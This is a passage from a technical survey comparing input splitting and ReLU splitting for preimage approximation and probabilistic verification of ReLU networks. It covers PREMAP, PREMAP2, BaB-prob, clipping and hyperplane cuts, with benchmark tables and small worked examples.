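Most over-approximations needed no splitting, because the preimage nearly filled the input region. Among those that needed it, the share that reached the target of 1.1 rose from 4% to 61% on the fully connected network and from none to 50% on the convolutional one. Judging by the completion rates, only about 15% and 11% of the over-approximation tasks on the two networks, respectively, needed splitting, so these shares are based on fewer cases.

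### How much comes from the new scores

Besides using different scores, PREMAP2 updates the ranges of other neurons after a split and draws extra samples. In these tests, it also processed two subregions at a time, while PREMAP processed one. The table therefore can't show how much the scores contributed. Björklund and colleagues tested this by switching off individual improvements on images from GTSRB, SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (general photographs), with both types of network.

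For under-approximations, the new scores gave the largest improvement, and a set of shortcuts also helped a lot. The tighter ranges had only a minor effect because the time spent computing them cancelled part of the gain. This was most noticeable on convolutional networks, and Björklund and colleagues suggest switching off the range updates for larger networks. The scores and shortcuts also gave the largest improvements for over-approximations.

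The balance score also undervalues the splits that PREMAP2 uses as shortcuts. If all the samples fall on one side of a neuron, the other side is either unreachable or has almost no volume. PREMAP2 finds all such neurons in one pass through the network and splits them together before it starts the computationally intensive tuning of the bounds. An under-approximation can drop the sides without samples and lose very little coverage. Each of these splits makes a neuron stable and leaves only one side that needs further work, but its balance score is 0, the lowest possible.

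## Which kind of split buys more coverage for the same computation?

Input splitting is usually recommended for problems with few inputs and ReLU splitting for problems with many, and Zhang and colleagues give this advice. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025), a paper on ordinary verification, explains that input splitting can make the number of subproblems grow exponentially with the input dimension, and that ReLU splitting scales better. But in the worst case, ReLU splitting is also exponential, in the number of unstable neurons. Determining which is better for a given problem requires knowing how much coverage a typical split of each kind adds and how long it takes.

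### What one split costs

Greedy input selection computes two candidate polytopes per feature, or 8 for Cartpole's four inputs and 1,568 for a 784-pixel image, but each cut adds only one polytope to the total.

PREMAP needs only one pass of the samples through the network to select a ReLU by balance. It then computes two polytopes, one for each side of the chosen neuron, regardless of how many inputs or neurons the network has.

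Greedy selection, rather than input splitting itself, is what requires so much computation for images. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on verifying systems with neural network controllers, describes two rules that need less computation. One cuts the longest edge. The other, BaBSB, estimates how much each cut would improve the bound, typically from the coefficients of linear bounds the program has already computed. With either rule, an input split also needs only two new polytopes.

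A score based on coefficients can still fail when the bounds are very loose. In the earlier three-feature example, the lower bound on the whole box was constant, so its coefficients were all 0 and could not be used to rank the features.

### How many neurons a split makes stable

A ReLU split is certain to make one neuron stable. An input cut may stabilise many neurons or none, and a simple model shows how this depends on the number of inputs. Let $d$ inputs each run from −1 to 1, and let every neuron in the first hidden layer have a pre-activation of the form

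$$z = c + \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \pm x_i.$$

The pre-activation ranges from $c-1$ to $c+1$, so the neuron is unstable if $c$ lies between −1 and 1. Splitting one feature at 0 raises the lower limit by $1/d$ on one half and lowers the upper limit by $1/d$ on the other. If the values of $c$ are evenly spread, a fraction $1/(2d)$ of the unstable neurons becomes stable on each half.

| Network | Inputs | Neurons in first hidden layer | Stabilised by one input cut |
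|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 4 | 64 | 8 |
| Lunarlander | 8 | 64 | 4 |
| Dubinsrejoin | 8 | 256 | 16 |
| MNIST | 784 | 100 | 0.06 |

The last column assumes that the whole first layer is unstable. In this model, an input cut stabilises more neurons than a ReLU split if the layer has more than $2d$ unstable neurons. On the MNIST network, stabilising one neuron would take about 16 input cuts. Real weights are unequal, so cutting a well-chosen feature can stabilise more neurons than the model predicts. An input cut also narrows the ranges in later layers.

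The number of stable neurons is only a rough guide to coverage, because coverage also depends on the directions in which the neurons switch. If ten neurons all switch at $x_1 = 0$, one input split there stabilises all of them. A ReLU split on one neuron also determines the signs of the other nine, but the standard bounding pass does not detect this, so the program may need up to 19 splits to stabilise all ten on both sides. PREMAP2's shortcuts can avoid most of this work.

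ReLU splitting is better when an important neuron switches along a slanted line. Let both inputs run from −1 to 1, and let the output condition be

$$g(x) = 0.1 - \max(x_1 - x_2,\, 0) \ge 0.$$

One ReLU split gives the exact preimage with two polytopes. Suppose an input-splitting program instead repeatedly divides every square that crosses the diagonal into four smaller squares, which takes three cuts per square.

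| Input cuts | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 0.476 |
| 9 | 0.727 |
| 21 | 0.886 |
| 45 | 0.993 |

ReLU splitting is far more efficient on this problem, even though there are only two inputs, because input splitting cuts along the axes and can only follow the diagonal in small steps.

### PREMAP's direct comparison

Zhang and colleagues compared input splitting and ReLU splitting on one input region for each of the three controllers, computing under-approximations with a target coverage of 0.75. The region column gives the range of the feature they varied in their other tests.

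| Controller | Region | Split | Polytopes | Coverage | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 0 to 0.1 | Input | 3 | 78.0% | 4.2 |
| | | ReLU | 106 | 75.3% | 12.6 |
| Lunarlander | −0.1 to 0 | Input | 36 | 75.1% | 35.1 |
| | | ReLU | 134 | 75.1% | 14.2 |
| Dubinsrejoin | −0.1 to 0 | Input | 2 | 94.5% | 3.6 |
| | | ReLU | 226 | 75.0% | 34.9 |

Input splitting needed fewer polytopes than ReLU splitting on every controller, which Zhang and colleagues attribute mainly to cuts that stabilise several neurons at once. It was also faster on Cartpole and Dubinsrejoin. On Lunarlander, it produced about a quarter as many polytopes but took about two and a half times as long. They attribute the longer time to the cost of greedy selection.

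On Lunarlander, input splitting averaged 0.97 seconds per polytope and ReLU splitting averaged 0.11. At that ratio, input splitting is faster overall only if it needs less than about a ninth as many polytopes. It needed far fewer than that on Cartpole and Dubinsrejoin, where ReLU splitting used 35 and 113 times as many. The times per polytope on those two controllers are less reliable, because the input splitting runs were so short that start-up time makes up much of the total.

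Even with a faster rule for choosing which input to split, input splitting might have been slower than ReLU splitting on Lunarlander. In the 2023 tests on that controller, cutting the longest edge took 77% as long as greedy selection. The same saving here would reduce input splitting's time from 35.1 seconds to about 27, still well above ReLU splitting's 14.2. This estimate is rough because the 2023 tests used a different region and an older greedy rule.

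The two methods also end at different coverages. On Dubinsrejoin, a single input cut reached 94.5% coverage, while ReLU splitting stopped as soon as it reached 75%. ReLU splitting would have needed more than 226 polytopes to match the input result, so the table understates the advantage of input splitting there.

The comparison used only one region per controller, so it is weak evidence of how often each kind of split does better. The regions are also small; Cartpole's angular velocity range is a tenth as wide as the narrowest range in the main tests. The choice of region can matter a lot. For Dubinsrejoin, input splitting needed 211 polytopes when the range was −0.1 to 0.1, but only 2 when it was −0.1 to 0.

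The selection rules weren't equally good either. PREMAP tried every feature for input splitting, but it chose neurons by balance, which was among the worst neuron scores in later tests. Some of the gap in polytope counts may therefore come from the choice of neuron.

### Controllers with a better ReLU rule

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* reports a test of PREMAP2 using only ReLU splits on parking, VCAS and the same controllers. Björklund and colleagues ran each version with ten random seeds and a ten-minute limit. The target coverage was 0.9 for parking and VCAS, and 0.75 for the controllers.

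| Task | Version | Coverage | Subregions | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | PREMAP2 | 0.918 | 2.0 | 0.05 |
| | PREMAP | 0.916 | 3.0 | 0.39 |
| VCAS | PREMAP2 | 0.931 | 17.0 | 0.16 |
| | PREMAP | 0.905 | 21.1 | 5.57 |
| Lunarlander | PREMAP2 | 0.750 | 813.8 | 36.6 |
| | PREMAP | 0.574 | 2,745.8 | 600.2 |
| Cartpole | PREMAP2 | 0.750 | 1,850.5 | 118.1 |
| | PREMAP | 0.424 | 1,601.7 | 600.1 |
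| Dubinsrejoin | PREMAP2 | 0.207 | 4,742.7 | 596.1 |
| | PREMAP | 0.000 | 1,159.0 | 600.2 |

PREMAP2 reached the target on Lunarlander and Cartpole, where the original version ran out of time. On Dubinsrejoin it stopped at 0.207 after ten minutes. Björklund and colleagues conclude that Cartpole and Dubinsrejoin are harder to approximate without input splitting.

Much of PREMAP2's improvement over PREMAP comes from speed. On the three controllers, it processed each subregion four to six times as fast, partly because it worked on two subregions at a time. On Cartpole, its splits also added more coverage on average. PREMAP2 reached a coverage of 0.750 with about 1,850 subregions, while PREMAP reached 0.424 with about 1,600.

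These times are not comparable with those in the previous table, because Björklund and colleagues used an Apple M4 Pro processor. The input regions also seem to differ. Zhang and colleagues reported that the original PREMAP reached 75% on Cartpole with 106 polytopes, whereas in the later test it covered less than half the preimage with 15 times as many. A different processor can't explain such a difference in coverage per subregion.

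Björklund and colleagues refer to the PREMAP paper for details of the tasks, and its appendix lists wider regions, with an angular velocity of −2 to 0 for Cartpole. If they used those regions, the earlier input-splitting results are a better comparison. Input splitting reached 0.75 with 66 polytopes on Cartpole and 67 on Lunarlander, so even PREMAP2's ReLU splits needed 28 and 12 times as many pieces, respectively. On Dubinsrejoin, input splitting reached the target with 677 polytopes, while PREMAP2 fell far short with more than 4,700 subregions.

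The two kinds of split are much closer on parking and VCAS. PREMAP with input splits needed an average of 4 polytopes for parking and 15 for VCAS, while PREMAP2 with ReLU splits needed 2 and 17 subregions. These problems have two and three varying inputs, fewer than any of the controllers, but their networks have only 20 or 21 hidden neurons, all in the first hidden layer, where a ReLU split leaves no band of undecided inputs. So input splitting doesn't always have a large advantage when there are few inputs.

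### BaB-prob: ReLU splits for probability bounds

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) uses ReLU splits to decide whether a network satisfies a linear output condition $g(X) > 0$ with at least a required probability when the input $X$ is random. If $X is uniformly distributed over a box, this probability is the preimage's share of the box. This is therefore almost the same problem as coverage, although the method only needs to bound the share, without describing the preimage.

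Each branch of the search is a set of split neurons with fixed signs. BaB-prob computes linear bounds for $g$ and for the split neurons' pre-activations, and then bounds the probability that an input satisfies the output condition and has the branch's signs:

$$p_\ell = P\big(\underline{g}(X) > 0,\ \underline{z}_j(X) \ge 0 \text{ for active } j,\ \overline{z}_j(X) < 0 \text{ for inactive } j\big),$$

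$$p_u = P\big(\overline{g}(X) > 0,\ \overline{z}_j(X) \ge 0 \text{ for active } j,\ \underline{z}_j(X) < 0 \text{ for inactive } j\big).$$

Up to boundary points, these are the same inequalities that earlier gave sound under- and over-approximating polytopes after a ReLU split. BaB-prob measures their probability instead of their volume. It sums the lower bounds over all branches, and separately the upper bounds, to bound the total probability. The answer is yes if the total lower bound reaches the required probability, and no if the total upper bound falls below it. Otherwise, BaB-prob takes the branch with the largest gap between $p_u$ and $p_\ell$ and splits another neuron.

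To choose the neuron, Wang and Tsiotras define its uncertainty level as the probability that an input falls where the linear bounds leave the neuron's sign open,

$$P\big(\underline{z}_j(X) < 0 \le \overline{z}_j(X)\big).$$

The uncertainty level is the probability of the band that a split on a deep neuron leaves out. BaB-prob-ordered splits all unstable neurons in one layer before moving to the next, starting with the first, so its uncertainty level is always 0. BaB+BaBSR-prob ranks the neurons by the verification score BaBSR and splits the highest-ranked one with an uncertainty level of at most 0.01.

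Wang and Tsiotras compared both versions with PROVEN, which computes linear bounds without splitting, and with PV, which splits only on inputs. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) introduced PV, which divides the input space into boxes because computing a probability over a box takes little work. On a collision avoidance problem, PV took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for SpaceScanner, an earlier method that divides the space into more general polytopes.

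The comparison included benchmarks from the 2025 verification competition, with Gaussian noise on the inputs, a required probability of 0.95 and a two-minute limit. The table gives the share of problems that each method decided in time.

| Benchmark | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob-ordered | BaB+BaBSR-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve | 2–5 | 0% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| linearizenn | 4 | 20% | 100% | 95% | 82% |
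| acasxu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% | 48% |
| safenlp | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99% | 100% |
| collins_rul_cnn | 400–800 | 92% | 94% | 95% | 97% |
| relusplitter, MNIST | 784 | 19% | 19% | 100% | 96% |
| cora | 784–3,072 | 19% | 17% | 59% | 34% |
| relusplitter, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 77% | 47% | 80% | 93% |
| cifar100 | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 52% | 57% |

PV did best on acasxu and linearizenn, which have five and four inputs. ReLU splitting did better on all benchmarks with 30 or more inputs, although collins_rul_cnn is weak evidence because PROVEN solved 92% of it without splitting.

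PV's results on the largest inputs make input splitting look worse than it is. On cifar100 and the CIFAR-10 problems, PV solved fewer cases than PROVEN, which doesn't split. Splitting a box and applying PROVEN's bounds to both halves should not give weaker bounds than applying them to the whole box, so much of the deficit must come from how PV bounds the probability. PV counts a box toward its lower bound only after proving the condition on the whole box, while PROVEN, BaB-prob and PREMAP can all count the part of a region on one side of a linear bound. A program that split inputs and also counted partial regions might do considerably better than PV.

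PV's probability bounds are certain, whereas BaB-prob's guarantees are statistical because it estimated each probability from 100,000 random samples in these tests. Wang and Tsiotras calculate a confidence above 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the problems BaB-prob solved.

### Is the number of inputs the cause?

The benchmark results only roughly fit the usual advice. Cersyve has two to five inputs, but BaB-prob solved all of it in less time than PV took to solve 92%. Input dimension also can't explain why, in PREMAP's direct comparison, ReLU splitting was faster on Lunarlander and input splitting was faster on Dubinsrejoin, since both have eight inputs.

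The number of neurons may explain part of the difference. Dubinsrejoin has 512 hidden neurons and Lunarlander has 128, so an input cut can stabilise more neurons in Dubinsrejoin, while a ReLU-splitting program may have to split more of them one at a time. The number of unstable neurons would be more useful than the total, but neither paper reports it for these tests.

Depth can't explain the differences between the controllers, because all three networks have two hidden layers. But BaB-prob's tests on MNIST show that depth matters in general. The MNIST networks all have 784 inputs and the same amount of noise, and the percentages refer to 30 images per network.

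| Hidden layers | Hidden neurons | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob-ordered | BaB+BaBSR-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 256 | 512 | 70% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 × 256 | 1,536 | 23% | 23% | 100% | 87% |
| 10 × 256 | 2,560 | 17% | 17% | 97% | 63% |
| 2 × 1,024 | 2,048 | 67% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 × 1,024 | 6,144 | 20% | 10% | 93% | 57% |
| 10 × 1,024 | 10,240 | 7% | 7% | 57% | 20% |

Every method solved fewer cases on the network with ten layers of 256 neurons than on the one with two layers of 1,024, although the two have similar numbers of neurons. A likely reason is that relaxation errors build up from layer to layer and leave more neurons unstable. Since both kinds of split were less successful on the deeper network, depth doesn't by itself favour either one. The layer-by-layer order was better than the BaBSR-based choice on the deep networks but worse on convolutional networks, whose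 first layers can contain tens of thousands of neurons.

The effect of the number of output constraints is unclear, because the results show no steady trend. ReLU splitting needed 35 times as many polytopes as input splitting on Cartpole (one constraint), 3.7 times as many on Lunarlander (three) and 113 times as many on Dubinsrejoin (six). BaB-prob can't clarify the effect because it handles only one output constraint at a time.

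For images, the number of pixels can also be misleading, because splitting on a fixed pixel achieves nothing. On the central 4 × 4 patch, where ReLU splitting reached a coverage of only 0.427, greedy input selection could skip the fixed pixels and compute 32 candidates per split, twice as many as for Lunarlander. The patch would be a good test for input splitting, but Zhang and colleagues report no test of it there. ProbSpec's poor results on traffic signs suggest that 27 or more free inputs may be too many for input splitting, although ProbSpec and PREMAP also differ in other ways.

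## Can input and ReLU splits work together in one run?

A PREMAP run uses either input splits or ReLU splits. The user sets a flag called SplitOnInput before the run, which determines whether every iteration cuts an input feature or splits a neuron. Zhang and colleagues present the two as alternatives for different applications, "but not both simultaneously". The abstract of their PREMAP paper describes dividing the input region "by splitting on input features and neurons", which can sound as if one search uses both. PREMAP2 concentrates on ReLU splits.

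The preimage method *BernBRS* chooses between input and neuron splits at every step, but it works on networks with polynomial activations. No published method appears to do the same for ReLU networks, though there are several ways to give one kind of split some of the benefits of the other.

### A small example

Let

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(x, 0) - \max(-x, 0)$$

on the interval from −2 to 4, with the output condition $f(x) \ge 0$. The output is $1 - |x|$, so the preimage runs from −1 to 1. Call the neuron with pre-activation $x$ neuron P and the one with pre-activation $-x$ neuron Q. On the whole interval, P ranges from −2 to 4 and Q from −4 to 2. Their chords are $2(x+2)/3$ and $(4-x)/3$, which gives the lower bound

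$$f(x) \ge 1 - \frac{2(x+2)}{3} - \frac{4-x}{3} = -\frac{x+5}{3}.$$

This is negative on the whole interval, so the coverage is 0. The table shows what different splits achieve.

| Split | Piece | Range of P | Range of Q | Lower bound on $f$ | Part covered | Total coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One midpoint cut | −2 to 1 | −2 to 1 | −1 to 2 | $(x-1)/3$ | no length | 0 |
| | 1 to 4 | active | inactive | $1-x$ | no length | |
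| Second cut, at −0.5 | −2 to −0.5 | inactive | active | $1+x$ | −1 to −0.5 | 1 |
| | −0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 1 | −1 to 0.5 | $(1-x)/3$ | −0.5 to 1 | |
| ReLU split on P, old range for Q | $x \ge 0$ | active | −4 to 2 | $-(1+2x)/3$ | none | 0 |
| | $x < 0$ | inactive | −4 to 2 | $(x-1)/3$ | none | |
| ReLU split on P, interval updated | 0 to 4 | active | inactive | $1-x$ | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| | −2 to 0 | inactive | active | $1+x$ | −1 to 0 | |

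The ReLU split is in the ideal place, but it gains nothing if the program keeps Q's old range. For positive $x$, Q outputs 0, while its chord still starts at 4/3. A Lagrange multiplier in the pass for $f$ doesn't help, because P is in the first hidden layer. Also splitting Q on both sides would give the exact preimage, but this takes three splits in total, and two of the four pieces contain at most the point $x = 0$.

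Midpoint cuts do worse here only because of where the interval lies. On the interval from −2 to 2, the midpoint is 0, so a single input cut produces the same two bounds as the last rows of the table and reaches full coverage. A ReLU split falls at the switching point wherever that is, but to benefit fully, the program also has to use the split to shrink the interval.

### Turning a ReLU split into a smaller box

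PREMAP2 does this for boxes with any number of inputs. Let $z$ be the pre-activation of the split neuron, and let $v$ be the list of pre-activations in an earlier layer, or the list of input features. A backward pass gives linear bounds

$$\underline{a}^\top v + \underline{b} \;\le\; z \;\le\; \overline{a}^\top v + \overline{b}.$$

On the side where $z \ge 0$, the upper bound must be non-negative as well. For each entry $v_j$, the program asks how far the other entries could help to satisfy this condition. Their largest possible contribution is

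$$c_j = \sum_{k \ne j} \max(\overline{a}_k \underline{v}_k,\; \overline{a}_k \overline{v}_k),$$

and $v_j$ has to supply the rest. The rule in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* is therefore

$$\underline{v}_j \leftarrow \max\!\left(\underline{v}_j,\; -\frac{c_j + \overline{b}}{\overline{a}_j}\right) \text{ if } \overline{a}_j > 0, \qquad \overline{v}_j \leftarrow \min\!\left(\overline{v}_j,\; -\frac{c_j + \overline{b}}{\overline{a}_j}\right) \text{ if } \overline{a}_j < 0.$$

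On the side where $z < 0$, the lower bound must be negative. The program uses $\underline{a}$ and $\underline{b}$, takes the smallest contribution of the other entries, and updates the opposite ends:

$$\overline{v}_j \leftarrow \min\!\left(\overline{v}_j,\; -\frac{c_j + \underline{b}}{\underline{a}_j}\right) \text{ if } \underline{a}_j > 0, \qquad \underline{v}_j \leftarrow \max\!\left(\underline{v}_j,\; -\frac{c_j + \underline{b}}{\underline{a}_j}\right) \text{ if } \underline{a}_j < 0,$$

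with $c_j = \sum_{k \ne j} \min(\underline{a}_k \underline{v}_k, \underline{a}_k \overline{v}_k)$. Dividing by a coefficient near zero can cause numerical errors, so PREMAP2 leaves a small margin there, which makes the new limits slightly looser. It then runs the usual bounding pass to update the layers after the ones it has tightened.

In the one-dimensional example, splitting P gives $x \ge 0$ on one side and $x \le 0$ on the other, which is the last case in the table. The rule also solves a two-input problem from the discussion of ReLU splits, where both inputs ran from −1 to 1 and the program split a neuron with pre-activation $x_1 - x_2 - 1$. The condition $x_1 - x_2 \ge 1$ requires $x_1 \ge 0$ and $x_2 \le 0$. Within these bounds, $x_1 + x_2$ ranges from −1 to 1, which is the narrower range that the standard pass missed.

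On the negative side of the same split, the box doesn't shrink, because each input can still take every value from −1 to 1. The two boxes therefore overlap, and the description must still include the sign of the split neuron to distinguish the pieces.

With many inputs, a ReLU split rarely shrinks the box by much. Suppose a neuron in the first layer gives $d$ inputs equal weight, as in the model used earlier to count stabilised neurons. One side's box can shrink only if that side is a corner of the original box with at most $1/d!$ of its volume. This is half the box for two inputs, about 4% for four and 0.0025% for eight. The other side, which has the rest of the volume, keeps the original box. This may help explain why tighter ranges had only a minor effect in PREMAP2's ablation on images. The rule works better when a few inputs dominate the neuron.

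### Relaxed and complete clipping

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to ordinary verification. It extends α,β-CROWN and reuses linear constraints that the verifier has already computed. The method has two versions, relaxed clipping and complete clipping.

Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box. For one linear constraint, its formula is the same as PREMAP2's rule for input features, and Zhou and colleagues prove that the result is the smallest box containing every point that satisfies the constraint. The program then evaluates the stored linear bounds again over the smaller box instead of repeating the backward pass for each neuron. For a network with about 6,200 hidden neurons, Zhou and colleagues report that this step takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for repeating the passes.

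Complete clipping uses the constraint directly to tighten the range of each neuron. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is at least $a^\top x + c$, and every relevant input satisfies $g^\top x + h \le 0$. Let the box have centre $\hat{x}$ and half-widths $\epsilon_j$. The best lower limit is then

$$\max_{\beta \ge 0}\; (a + \beta g)^\top \hat{x} - \sum_j |a_j + \beta g_j|\,\epsilon_j + c + \beta h.$$

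Every $\beta \ge 0$ gives a valid bound. The expression is piecewise linear in $\beta$, with breakpoints where some $a_j + \beta g_j$ is zero, so the program can sort these breakpoints and find the best $\beta$ exactly, without gradient descent. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time.

Complete clipping can stabilise a neuron when relaxed clipping achieves nothing. Let both inputs run from −1 to 1, let the constraint be $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$, and consider a neuron with pre-activation $2x_1 + x_2 - 1$. Relaxed clipping can't shrink the box, so the neuron keeps its range of −4 to 2. For the upper limit, complete clipping subtracts $\beta(x_1 + x_2)$, which is zero or negative wherever the constraint holds. The largest value over the box is then

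$$|2 - \beta| + |1 - \beta| - 1,$$

which falls from 2 at $\beta = 0$ to 0 at $\beta = 1$. The upper limit is now 0, so the neuron is inactive.

Linear programming would find similar limits but take much longer. Zhou and colleagues measured 0.0028 seconds per round for their method and 2.47 seconds for the commercial solver Gurobi, even when they capped Gurobi at ten iterations.

The constraints come from the signs fixed so far when the verifier splits on neurons, and from the output bounds when it splits on inputs. The property holds wherever $\underline{g}(x) \ge 0$ in a box, so only the part with $\underline{g}(x) \le 0$ needs more work. After the next input split, the verifier uses this constraint to clip both halves.

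Zhou and colleagues tested clipping with input splits on three benchmarks from the verification competition. The table gives the number of subproblems, in millions, and the total time for the problems each version solved. "Relaxed" includes clipping after the cut.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Time (s) | Relaxed | Time (s) | Complete | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 | 115 | 66.4 | 98 | 5.3 | 84 |
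| acasxu | 7.2 | 281 | 2.6 | 150 | 1.5 | 169 |
| nn4sys | 4.4 | 1,581 | 2.3 | 1,166 | 2.1 | 2,846 |

Complete clipping always left the fewest subproblems, cutting their number by 96% on lsnc. However, it was slower than relaxed clipping on acasxu, and on nn4sys it took 80% longer than no clipping. It was most useful on hard stability problems for controllers. For one flying-robot problem, the verifier without clipping ran out of time after three days, while relaxed clipping took about 58 hours and complete clipping took 22. On a larger version of the problem, only complete clipping finished.

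The gains were smaller with neuron splits. Adding clipping to β-CROWN raised the number of verified cases from 60 to 63 on cifar10-resnet, from 119 to 126 on cifar100 and from 135 to 140 on tinyimagenet. Clip-and-Verify therefore works with both kinds of split, but these experiments used only one kind per benchmark, so they did not test mixing both in one tree.

### What clipping could do for preimages

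Clipping with the signs of split neurons can be used in preimage approximation without changes, because the proof for the polytopes requires only bounds that are valid on the current piece. PREMAP2 already uses the box version. Complete clipping would be equally sound, but its effect on coverage is untested.

Clipping with output bounds needs more care. A verifier can discard the part of a box where it has proved the property. In an under-approximation, this part is the result, so the program has to save it as a polytope first. If there are several output inequalities, the unproven remainder is every point where at least one lower bound is negative. This is a union of half-spaces, and the smallest box around it may be the original box.

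Upper bounds are more convenient because every point of the preimage satisfies $\overline{g}_i(x) \ge 0$ for all output inequalities, so a program can clip with all of them without losing any of the preimage. In the one-dimensional example, this makes splitting unnecessary. With a slope of 1 for P and 0 for Q, the upper bound is $f(x) \le 1 - x$, which clips the interval to $[-2, 1]$. With the slopes exchanged, it is $f(x) \le 1 + x$, which clips the interval further to $[-1, 1]$. On this interval, the two chords add up to 1, so the lower bound on $f$ is 0 everywhere and the coverage is 1.

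For an under-approximation, PREMAP would have to compute upper bounds as well as the lower bounds it already uses. Neither PREMAP paper tests this. *BernBRS* uses the output condition this way, alternating between computing forward bounds and contracting the box and neuron ranges backward, and proves that the contraction never removes a preimage point. The extra passes are worthwhile only if the smaller boxes save enough splits.

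### Cutting the input space along a neuron's boundary

Clipping still produces boxes, which fit slanted boundaries poorly. In *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, Hjort and Rezine (2026) instead cut the input space along hyperplanes taken from the bounds of an unstable neuron. Their tool, DCut, is an input-splitting verifier, but it chooses each cut to fix the state of a neuron.

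If the linear bounds on the neuron's pre-activation are $\underline{z}(x)$ and $\overline{z}(x)$, DCut creates up to three pieces:

- $\underline{z}(x) \ge 0$, where the neuron is active;
- $\overline{z}(x) \le 0$, where it is inactive;
- $\underline{z}(x) \le 0 \le \overline{z}(x)$, where its state remains open.

In the first hidden layer, the two bounds are equal, so the third piece has no volume. For a deeper neuron, the third piece is the band that a ReLU split with linear constraints leaves out of an under-approximation.

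DCut then changes coordinates so that one new axis is perpendicular to the cut, which turns the condition on the neuron into a limit on one variable. A linear programming solver finds the new limits, and DCut runs the bounding pass with the coordinate change as an extra linear layer. It also keeps the neuron ranges it has already found and runs the pass again in the original coordinates.

Hjort and Rezine illustrate this with a network that computes the maximum of two inputs between 0 and 1 as

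$$\max(x, 0) + \max(y - x, 0).$$

The goal is to prove that the output is at most 1. The first neuron is always active, and bounding the second by its chord proves only that the output is at most 1.5. Cutting along $y = x$ makes the second neuron active on one side and inactive on the other. In the new coordinates, the limit on the active side is still 1.5, because the rotated box includes points outside the original square. The second pass uses the original coordinates with the neuron fixed as active, and gives an output of $y$, which is at most 1. On the inactive side, the output is $x$.

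Ordinary input cuts can never finish this proof, because the upper limit on the output over any square of side $s$ at the corner $(1, 1)$ is $1 + s/2$, which exceeds 1. This matters much less for a preimage approximation. The preimage of "output at most 1" is the whole unit square, and the uncut square gives a coverage of 0.5. Dividing it into four smaller squares, which takes three cuts, raises the coverage to 0.875, and dividing the corner square again raises it to 0.969. The hyperplane cut is still better, since it gives full coverage with two polytopes, but part of its advantage in verification comes from the need to prove the property at every point.

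Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal, an older verifier that cuts along single features, on the ACAS Xu aircraft collision avoidance networks, which have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. DCut needed fewer subproblems in 93.5% of the cases. In one case it verified 17,532 subproblems while ReluVal verified 621,592, and in another it verified 64 while ReluVal verified 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 11.6% of the cases, which Hjort and Rezine attribute to the linear programs. The comparison doesn't show how DCut would perform against newer verifiers with tuned slopes.

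These cuts are useful for preimages because all three pieces have flat sides and together fill the subregion. The software could compute one polytope on each piece and treat the band as an ordinary subregion for further splitting. Nobody appears to have tested this. The number of linear programs would be an obstacle for images. If each input coordinate needs one for its lower limit and one for its upper limit, a piece needs 10 linear programs for ACAS Xu but 1,568 for a 784-pixel image. The closed formula for relaxed clipping could replace them, but it would give looser boxes.

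### What a mixed search tree would need

Some networks would benefit from choosing the kind of split at each step. One example is the earlier case of ten neurons that all switch at $x_1 = 0$, with both inputs between −1 and 1, plus a neuron that switches along $x_1 = x_2$. An input cut at $x_1 = 0$ stabilises the ten neurons, and one ReLU split on each half stabilises the last neuron, so the bounds are exact after three splits. Input cuts alone could only approximate the diagonal in small steps, while ReLU splits alone, without range updates, could need up to 21 splits.

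But if the program shrinks the box after a ReLU split, splitting any of the ten neurons has the same effect as the input cut, so PREMAP2 can match the mixed search on this example. A mixed tree is more useful when no single neuron switches exactly where an input cut would help.

Both kinds of split are easy to record, since each subregion needs just an input box and a list of neurons with fixed signs. *Closing the Loop* already combines such information for yes-or-no verification of control systems, where each subproblem contains an input box, limits on the system's state at later time steps, and ranges for the controller's split neurons. The difficult parts for a preimage method are the score and the shape of the final pieces.

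#### A common score

PREMAP's current input and balance scores can't be compared with each other. The input score is a smoothed volume. The balance score compares the volumes of the two pieces but doesn't estimate how much more of the preimage the polytopes would cover. PREMAP2 divides each of its neuron scores by the largest value among the candidate neurons, so the highest-scoring neuron looks about equally good whether splitting it would help a lot or hardly at all.

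*BernBRS* solves this by measuring both kinds of split by the reduction they should bring in the gap between the upper and lower output bounds. The gap is an exact sum of contributions from the neurons, and splitting neuron $j$ should remove about three quarters of its contribution $\theta_j$. Cutting feature $i$ should remove about

$$\sum_j \theta_j \left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}S_{ji}\right)^2\right),$$

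where $S_{ji}$ is the share of neuron $j$'s range that comes from feature $i$. The method uses the kind of split with the higher value.

If all inputs have equal shares, an input cut should remove 23% of the gap for four inputs, 12% for eight and 0.13% for 784. Splitting one of 100 equally important neurons should remove 0.75%. A run guided by the score would therefore cut an input for the small controllers and split a neuron for the image, without a rule based directly on the number of inputs.

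The formula would need to change for ReLU networks. It assumes that halving a neuron's range divides its relaxation error by four, which is typical of smooth activations. A ReLU has a kink at zero, so halving a range centred on zero only halves the error, while splitting the neuron at the kink removes it. Both differences would shift the choice towards neuron splits.

A smaller gap also doesn't guarantee more covered volume, so PREMAP's smoothed volume may be a better common scale. In the one-dimensional example, it averages 0.13 before any split, 0.24 after a ReLU split with the old range for Q, 0.30 after the midpoint cut and 0.38 after a ReLU split with the interval updated. The score would select the ReLU split over the input cut only if the program updates the interval.

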